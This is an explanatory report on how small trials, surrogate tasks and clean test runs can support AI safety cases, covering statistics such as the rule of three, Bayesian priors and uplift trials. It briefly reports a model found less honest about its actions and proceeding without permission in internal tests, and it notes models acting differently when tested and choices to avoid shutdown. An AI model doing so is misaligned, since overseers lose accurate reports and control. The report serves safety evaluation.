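# How far small trials and surrogate models can support safety claims about AI systems

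## What does a safety claim need when the system itself cannot be tested?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, together with the evidence behind it. In nuclear power, rail and the petrochemical industry, regulators can require one before they license an installation or an operator. In recent years researchers, governments and some AI companies have tried to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Their aim is to help company leaders or regulators judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

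Nobody can deliberately cause the harms that worry people most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, just to measure them. Developers instead test substitutes, such as a harmless task, an earlier model or a few dozen volunteers. How well these tests support a safety claim depends partly on statistics and partly on how closely the substitute resembles the real thing.

### Claim, argument and evidence

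*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once assured safety by showing that a design followed the rules. Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, which gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case instead requires the developer to persuade a reviewer who presumes the system is unsafe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the case to "a given application in a given environment".

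In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The claim is about outcomes. In the sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, it is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They also ask for a scope, which states who gets access, which safeguards are running and when the case expires. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. If a report lists forty test scores and then declares the model safe, it contains a claim and evidence, but the reader has to guess why the scores should imply the claim.

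Critics object that a safety case can give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl, Sett and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Even so, a written argument is useful because a reviewer can see each step and challenge it.

The kind of claim determines what evidence it needs. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort safety arguments by what they assume about the model. An inability claim is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with nothing to restrain it. A control claim is that safeguards such as monitoring, filters or limits on access would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it. A trustworthiness claim is that the model might be able to cause the harm but would not use that ability harmfully. The remaining category, deference to the judgement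 of trusted AI advisers, is for much more powerful systems.

To support an inability claim, testers show that the model still fails after they have tried as hard as they can to make it succeed, an effort called elicitation. To support a claim about safeguards, they try equally hard to get past them, and fail. Claims about behaviour are harder to support, because they extend to circumstances that nobody tried and because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. They can be easy to refute, however. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In those tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These results counted against a claim of good behaviour much more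 heavily than clean results would have counted in its favour.

In 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a system is unable to cause harm, because methods for testing abilities were the most developed. They also expected that such claims would no longer hold as models improve.

### Why a direct test may be impossible

Some tests would cause the harm they are meant to assess. To test directly whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, an experimenter would have to let novices try, which is dangerous and a crime in most countries.

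Other harms are too rare to observe. If the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance of harm per year, an evaluator would have to watch ten million copies of the deployment for a year to expect a single event. Clymer and colleagues describe a related problem, the "black swan", which is an input so rare that evaluators never sample it but common enough to appear among the far larger number of inputs in real use. Tests without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate, but for very rare harms that bound is too high to be useful.

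A company deciding whether to begin a training run has no finished model to test, so all the test results in its safety case must come from some other model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI set out in late September 2026 how it would make a safety case for training new models. The usual approach is to look for precursor capabilities, which are abilities that should appear before the dangerous one does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that no current method can show that the precursor comes first, or that it comes early enough to serve as a warning.

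A deployed system also keeps changing. Developers update the model, alter the filters and connect new tools, while users find better ways to prompt it. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore ties each result to a particular configuration and gives it a review date and an expiry date.

### What stands in for the real thing

The target is whatever the safety claim is about: the deployed system, its real users and the real harm. A surrogate is anything testers examine in place of the target.

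The surrogate may be a task, as when volunteers carry out a harmless laboratory procedure in place of a dangerous one. It may be a model, such as an earlier version of the one the company will release. It may be data, such as AdvBench, a set of 520 test prompts that Kaur (2026) examines in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* as a surrogate for everything users might type. It may be a setting, such as a sealed-off computer network in place of a company's live one. Participants can also be surrogates for people who mean harm, as in OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 in biology, which enrolled 50 experts and 50 students, according to the list of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

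A single experiment usually makes several of these substitutions at once, and each needs a reason.

### Two inferences, and only one improves with more data

Uplift is the increase in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it. Suppose a developer measures it in an uplift trial, which compares people who have the system with people who have only other tools, usually the internet. Thirty students attempt a harmless laboratory exercise with the model and thirty attempt it without. Six in each group succeed, so the observed uplift is zero. (The trial is invented.)

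Statistical inference from these sixty students estimates the true value on the surrogate, which is the uplift that the same trial would show with an unlimited number of similar students. With six successes in each group of thirty, the usual 95% interval for the uplift extends about 20 percentage points either way. With 3,000 students in each group and the same success rates, it extends about 2 points either way.

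The inference to the target goes from the true uplift for students doing a harmless exercise to the uplift the released model would give people who mean harm and attempt a dangerous procedure. It rests on a linking assumption, which is that a result on the surrogate holds for the target. Increasing the trial from sixty students to six thousand does not strengthen this assumption, because the students are no more like attackers and the exercise is still harmless.

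A little algebra separates the two. Let *D* be the uplift observed in the trial, *S* the true uplift on the surrogate and *T* the uplift at the target. Then

*T* = *D* + (*S* − *D*) + (*T* − *S*).

The term *S* − *D* is sampling error, and its typical size falls with the square root of the number of participants. The term *T* − *S* is the gap between surrogate and target, which does not depend on the number of participants. To show that *T* is at most 5 points, the developer needs an upper bound on *S*, say 2 points, and a reason to believe that *T* exceeds *S* by no more than 3. If the developer is only 70% sure about the gap, this argument cannot support more than 70% confidence that *T* is at most 5 points, however many students enrol.

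According to Kaur, a test needs a large enough sample, inputs that represent real use, and some assurance that passing reflects a general safety property rather than a learned ability to pass the test. Collecting more data of the same kind addresses only the sample size.

Tests can greatly understate what a model can do. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of vulnerability. A later project built better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, and the same model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. More runs of the original set-up would have measured the 5% more precisely without revealing the higher rate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who cite the case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations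 can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. For misuse, however, they allow a weaker standard that evaluators might in principle meet. Evaluators need not find the model's true limit if they are better than any likely attacker at drawing out its abilities.

When the real outcome is safe to observe, a developer can estimate the link between test results and that outcome from experience. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines single changes to an AI system and the range of effects on real users that goes with a given change in the offline test score. A benchmark that ranks different models correctly does not establish this range, because ranking many models is different from predicting the effect of one change. To estimate the range, a developer needs records of past changes that include both the change in score and the effect on users. No such records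 exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so support for the link has to come from reasoning about the task, from experts, or from less severe harms that did occur.

A surrogate must err on the side of danger, but it need not match the target. In the standard inability argument that Clymer and colleagues set out, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the dangerous plan either. Developers then train the model on those tasks, and it still fails. This argument can fail if the tasks are badly chosen. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* that success on the proxy task must be *necessary* for success at the real one, and that an unforeseen route around it breaks the argument. They think domain experts might justify this assumption for misuse by people, but they see no clear way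 to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might take a route that no human would think of.

### Measuring the right ability, and carrying the result elsewhere

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics: users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and a benchmark score matters only so far as it reflects that ability. In a safety evaluation, a model may score well on a written quiz about laboratory technique by recalling published protocols, but the ability of concern is getting a beginner through a procedure that keeps going wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into parts that a reviewer can check separately, including whether the tasks cover every important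 aspect of the ability and whether the scores predict later performance. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, notes that few if any have gone through this kind of validation, so agreement between a new benchmark and an old one may only mean that both are wrong in the same way.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, models and settings. An exercise in a well-equipped teaching laboratory might measure practical skill well but be a poor guide to what a person could do alone with poor equipment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading a single trial as information about one configuration of model version, task and participants. This advice is harder to follow for AI than for a drug because AI models change so quickly. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026),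 Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners of such trials. Their recurring difficulties included rapidly changing models, users whose starting point shifts, and participants with very unequal experience of AI.

### One claim, link by link

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes asking of any test result, "What claim does this measurement support, under which conditions, and with what assumptions?" One of the main claims in a hypothetical safety case might be that, with its safeguards, a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure by no more than 5 percentage points. This margin is the largest effect the developer considers acceptable. Suppose the evidence is the larger version of the student trial, with its upper bound of about 2 percentage points, and that the students used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards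 on.

| Link | What the trial had | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Random assignment to model or internet only | The internet-only group used no AI and got no answers from the other group |
| Sample | 3,000 students in each group | The developer fixed the outcome and the analysis before seeing the data |
| Task | A harmless exercise | The model helps with the dangerous procedure no more than with the exercise |
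| People | Students | Novices who mean harm gain no more from the model than students do |
| Model | An earlier version | The released version gives no more help, even with the best prompts and tools users will find |
| Safeguards | Students who used the model as instructed | Determined misusers get past the safeguards no more often than the students did |
| Setting | One laboratory, fixed hours | Extra months, other AI tools or a helper do not add to the uplift |
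| Time | One month of testing | No update or newly published way round the safeguards raises the uplift during deployment |
| Margin | Five points, on average | A rise of that size is tolerable, given how many people might try |

The conditions from task to time need not hold exactly. The bound of 2 points leaves a margin of 3 points, and the combined effect of all the gaps must not exceed it.

Comparing people who use the model with an internet-only group can make the model look safer than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in, and that participants without the model may use a commercial one after hours. Either would help the internet-only group, so the trial would underestimate the uplift. The standard also notes that incentives may change performance dramatically. Someone who intends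 harm may persist through repeated failures that would lead a student participant to give up.

The developer can give the students either the model with its safeguards on or a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse harmful requests. The first option tests the claim as worded, but only if the students try as hard as an attacker would to get past the safeguards. The second tests the model without the safeguards, so a bound below five points would support an inability claim, which is stronger than the developer needs. If the bound were above five points, the safety claim would depend entirely on the safeguards, and the developer would need separate evidence about them.

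Setting the margin requires a judgement about consequences, which the trial cannot provide. If 1,000 novices made the attempt, a five-point margin would allow up to 50 additional completions. If their chance of success without the model was one in a thousand, a five-point increase would multiply it about fifty times. The claim concerns an average, so it would still be true of a model that gave nine in ten novices no help and raised the chance of success by fifty points for each of the rest.

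## What does a run of tests without a failure show?

A developer sends a model 520 harmful requests, and the model refuses every one. Results like this are common in safety reports because such tests are much cheaper than a trial with volunteers. A run without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. Whether the bound is low enough depends on how rare the harm has to be.

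### The rule of three

Suppose every test fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

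The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

For 520 tests without a failure, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one failure in 174 tests. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 0.57%, a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability would also depend on what one believed before the test.

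If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the model would pass all 520 tests about 95% of the time. On a service that handles ten million such requests a day, it would fail 1,000 times a day, and the 520 tests could not have ruled out 57,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to one failure a day takes 30 million.

These daily figures assume that every request resembles the test prompts, but most real requests are harmless. If only one request in a thousand is for dangerous help, the same failure rate produces one failure a day. That might be tolerable if the failure is a wrong answer about medication, but not if it is usable instructions for a weapon.

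### How far a clean result should move belief

A likelihood ratio measures how well a test result distinguishes a dangerous system from a safe one. It is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of danger unchanged, and a ratio of one tenth divides them by ten.

In her July 2026 preprint, Kaur compares a dangerous model, with harm rate *p*, with an acceptable one that has half that rate. She chose half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The dangerous model passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and the acceptable one with probability (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

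[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*/2).

The approximation depends only on *np*, the average number of failures the dangerous model would produce. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100, *np* is about five, so seeing no failures would be surprising if the model were dangerous. The ratio is 0.07, and someone who started at even odds should put the chance of danger at about 7%. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, *np* is about half, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance of danger falls only from 50% to 44%. At 1 in 10,000 it falls only to 49%, because the dangerous model would almost certainly have passed too.

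Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean tests each conclusion needs:

| What the clean result should do | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a model with this harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

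The largest of the eight public test suites she examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every entry in the first column, one in the second and none in the third. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure would not halve the odds.

The shift in odds a developer needs depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing, Kaur's rule requires the hundredfold cut in the odds that it is unsafe.

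In her set-up, a single failure can count in the model's favour. Over 520 prompts, a dangerous model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better. This makes sense for a common, moderate harm such as rude language, but little sense for a catastrophe, where nobody would accept half the dangerous rate. If the acceptable rate is close to zero, one failure is nearly conclusive evidence against the model. A run without failures is also stronger evidence, so a given cut in the odds needs about half as many prompts, but the number still grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer.

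The calculation assumes that each harm rate is fixed and that the trials are independent. Kaur took her rates from published estimates, which she describes as sparse, and applied the same rates to all eight suites. She does not claim the mathematics is new, and she credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

A harm rate also depends on the whole testing procedure, not only on the model. If graders count borderline answers as failures, the rate rises, and a run without failures may then be informative with a feasible number of tests. A skilled attack can help even more. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate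 of 1 in 1,000. To use this argument, however, testers have to measure the 90% on models already known to be dangerous. They must also count the campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attacker chose each prompt based on the last reply.

### Similar prompts count for less

People who write benchmarks often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others, so ten variations carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

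1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. The design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is 274, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If all ten prompts in a family always gave the same result, there would be only 52 separate tests and the bound would be 5.6%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in these formulas gives only an approximation. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families and gives a bound of about 0.8% in this example.

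Repeated attempts at the same prompt raise a similar problem. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. That count can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. But users receive individual answers, and as Kaur points out, the published count isn't enough to work out what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

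Developers also count tests differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results from several developers. For one result, OpenAI ran a single task repeatedly, while for another, Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model up to 30 attempts at each. The rule of three requires a count of independent trials, so neither number can be used in it directly. Some reports give "0%" with no denominator, which could mean no failures in 50 trials or, after rounding, two in 500.

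### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into the same limit decades ago. Civil aviation requires critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation, not counting software faults. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

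In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take to show that software meets a comparable standard. Their standard was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per ten billion hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Ten thousand copies running at the same time would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

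Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but progress slows because common faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement using data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

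A fix can also add a new fault, so the repaired version has to run for a long time before anyone can be confident in it. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model after a red team breaks it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) partly solves this by setting a limit on the chance of a failure that existing mitigations would not address, so failures of a type already dealt with no longer count against the system. The method requires someone to judge reliably whether two failures are of the same type, and the test inputs still have to be independent.

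Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million.

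A good record on earlier products does not help much either. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again started with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a company with ten safe releases would have a one in twelve chance of failing with the eleventh, and even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

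The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. This figure follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For injuries, which are about 70 times more common than deaths, a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same. If deaths did occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million.

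Language models are easier to test in bulk than aircraft or cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Running thirty million prompts is expensive but feasible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) noted that cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt is then whether the test set-up is sound and whether the check on each output is correct. For a language model, the check is usually a human grader or another model. If the grader misses half of all failures, 30,000 outputs with no reported failures bound the failure rate at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

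Mathematical proof can reduce the number of tests that some software needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion runs, which takes three billion tests without a failure to show. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by probability, three million such tests on the rest are enough. This works for programs whose behaviour can be written down precisely, which is hard to do for a model that answers open-ended questions.

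### Starting from what engineers already know

The calculation for driverless cars uses only a car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. Bayesian statistics can account for this confidence by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it with the test results. But engineers can rarely defend a complete prior.

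*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only partial prior knowledge, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence after the tests.

An invented example shows how much this saves. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that a model fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and begins with confidence θ that it fails at most once in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the rest just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable model has its best chance of passing. After *n* clean tests the odds that the claim is true are

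[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.0001)]ⁿ,

and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. A developer who starts at 50% needs about 32,700 tests, slightly more than the rule of three asks for. One who starts at 90% needs about 8,300, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

So prior knowledge reduces the testing needed only if it is already strong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could bring the test mileage for cars down to a feasible level if confidence is fairly high to begin with. For very rare harms, even strong prior knowledge leaves a lot of testing to do. If the limit is 1 in 10 million, and the developer begins 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million, about 8.3 million tests are still needed.

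The method can also handle tests that are not independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor state how likely it is that one failure makes the next more or less probable. The initial confidence still has to come from elsewhere. For a car, it might come from engineering analysis and experience with earlier vehicles. It is much less clear what would justify 90% confidence in a new AI model with abilities its predecessors lacked.

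### Extrapolating from near misses

The other reply is that a test can reveal more than pass or fail. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer to a given query the query's elicitation probability. If testers can measure this probability, they can assess the risk from a query even when it has never produced a harmful answer.

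They then look at how the *highest* elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They take the ten highest values in a small test set, convert each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger set. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The line then predicts about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line, though it allows other shapes.

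Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. In most of these experiments, they computed the probability of one particular harmful answer instead of sampling answers. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help.

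Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed badly. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries, instead of only the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

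A smaller test, closer to real use, sampled between 100 and 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the model likely to choose the bad action, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

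Extrapolation is therefore useful as a warning. If the line predicts failures at 100,000 queries, a developer can act before any user sees one. It is a weaker basis for calling a model safe, since forecasts are often off by a factor of ten or more and depend on only ten data points. The researchers also never forecast beyond about a thousandfold increase in queries, because they needed to check the predictions. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to one day of a service with ten million daily requests would be a ten-thousandfold increase.

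Several follow-ups in 2026 reduce the computation needed to measure small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects the estimate for the steering. It also uses extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test set. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of its sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare outcome.

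However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of methods depends on how one counts the computation used, and suggests that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used rare-event estimation to measure the probability of excessive use of computing resources in ten open-weight models and two frontier ones. The probabilities hold for a reference set of prompts.

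Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated deployment queries from the same source, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. Real attackers are not limited to that source. An attacker who notices that one kind of request nearly worked will send more like it, and harmful answers could then arrive much sooner than the line predicts.

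## What can a trial with few participants rule out?

Uplift trials are slow and expensive because they need people. One eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial ran. Many trials are smaller. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who discussed 16 uplift studies, of which the median had 110 participants and the smallest had fewer than 20.

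A trial with few participants can easily miss a large effect. Whether such a trial supports a safety claim depends on which hypothesis the developer tries to reject.

### Random assignment and chance

In an uplift trial, the control group does not get the AI. If participants chose their own group, the more confident ones might choose the AI, and any extra skill they had could be mistaken for uplift. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. In a small trial, however, the groups can still differ a lot by chance. If four of ten participants are unusually good at laboratory work, a random split into two groups of five puts two of them in each group less than half the time.

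Suppose that four of the five people with the AI succeed, and one of the five without it. To check whether chance could explain this, Fisher's exact test assumes that the AI makes no difference, so the same five people would have succeeded in either group. There are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, and 26 of these put at least four of the successful people in the AI group. The probability of such a division, called the one-sided *p*-value, is 26/252, or about 0.10. This is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the difference is "not significant".

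There could still be a difference. The people with the AI succeeded four times as often as those without it, and a 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about zero to 83 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a useless model and a very dangerous one.

If none of five participants succeeds, the trial rules out little, even though the result looks more reassuring. It is still consistent with a true success rate of 45%, by the formula for a run of tests without a failure.

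For larger groups, a good approximation to the 95% interval is

(*a* − *c*) ± 1.96 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*],

where *a* is the success rate with the AI, *c* the rate in the control group and *n* the number of people in each group.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial needs about 140 people in each group to have 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With five people in each group, the same rise would produce a significant result in fewer than one in 500 trials. A non-significant result from the small trial is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model would nearly always produce the same result. A non-significant result from the larger trial would divide the odds of a ten-point uplift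 by nearly five.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state what an uplift experiment has enough statistical power to show and what it does not, especially when the sample is small.

### Making danger the hypothesis to reject

The usual test assumes that the AI makes no difference and rejects this assumption only if the evidence against it is strong, so a developer who collects little evidence gets to keep the assumption. This is reasonable when a company is trying to prove that its product helps people, because weak evidence then counts against the company. In a safety case, weak evidence counts in the developer's favor.

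A safety claim should start from the hypothesis that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, which is the largest acceptable effect. The developer sets the margin before the trial, calculates an upper bound on the uplift, and claims safety only if the bound is below the margin. Medical researchers use the same reasoning in non-inferiority trials to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. For a 95% upper bound, the developer uses the formula above with a plus sign and 1.645 in place of 1.96, because only one end of the interval matters.

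Checking only whether a difference is significant can lead to the wrong conclusion about safety, as two invented trials with a margin of ten percentage points show. In the first, two of 40 people succeed without the AI and four of 40 with it. The five-point difference is far from significant, but its upper bound is about 15 points, so the safety claim fails. In the second, 20 of 400 people succeed without the AI and 36 of 400 with it. The four-point difference is significant (*p* ≈ 0.03), so the AI almost certainly gives some uplift, but the upper bound is 7 points, so the safety claim passes.

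The number of people a developer needs depends on the margin and on how much uplift the model really gives. The table assumes that 5% of the control group succeed and that the developer wants an 80% chance of passing:

| True uplift | People in each group, margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 240 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 80 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 3 points | 150 | 1,900 | Cannot reliably pass |

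A trial with a few dozen people can therefore support a safety claim only if the margin is wide. A narrow margin may require thousands of participants, even if the model is harmless. The developer also has to publish the margin in advance, because anyone who has seen an upper bound of 7 points can find reasons to accept a margin of 8.

### Mistakes that make a model look safe

Careless work in a trial usually shrinks the measured difference between the groups. That makes it harder to show that a drug works, but it helps a developer who wants to show that an AI system's uplift is small. For example, if three in ten people in the control group secretly use the AI and benefit as much as the group given access, a true uplift of 10 points appears as 7.

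One of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group would struggle to get the drug. Practitioners suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the trial, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers could then exclude their data, but the remaining groups may no longer be alike. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing all participants by assigned group, and separately estimating the effect on those who followed the rules. A safety claim should hold in both analyses, because the first includes participants who cheated.

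Inexperience can hide uplift as well. A practitioner at an AI company said that a complete novice might gain little from a model at first but succeed with it after six months of practice. Another pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, but a safety decision depends on how well they will use it in the years after release. Researchers can train the participants first, although this won't reproduce years of experience.

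A model may also change during the study. One team noticed that its chosen model refused more requests after an update, and it could no longer use the earlier version. If nobody notices such a change, the trial measures a mixture of two models.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

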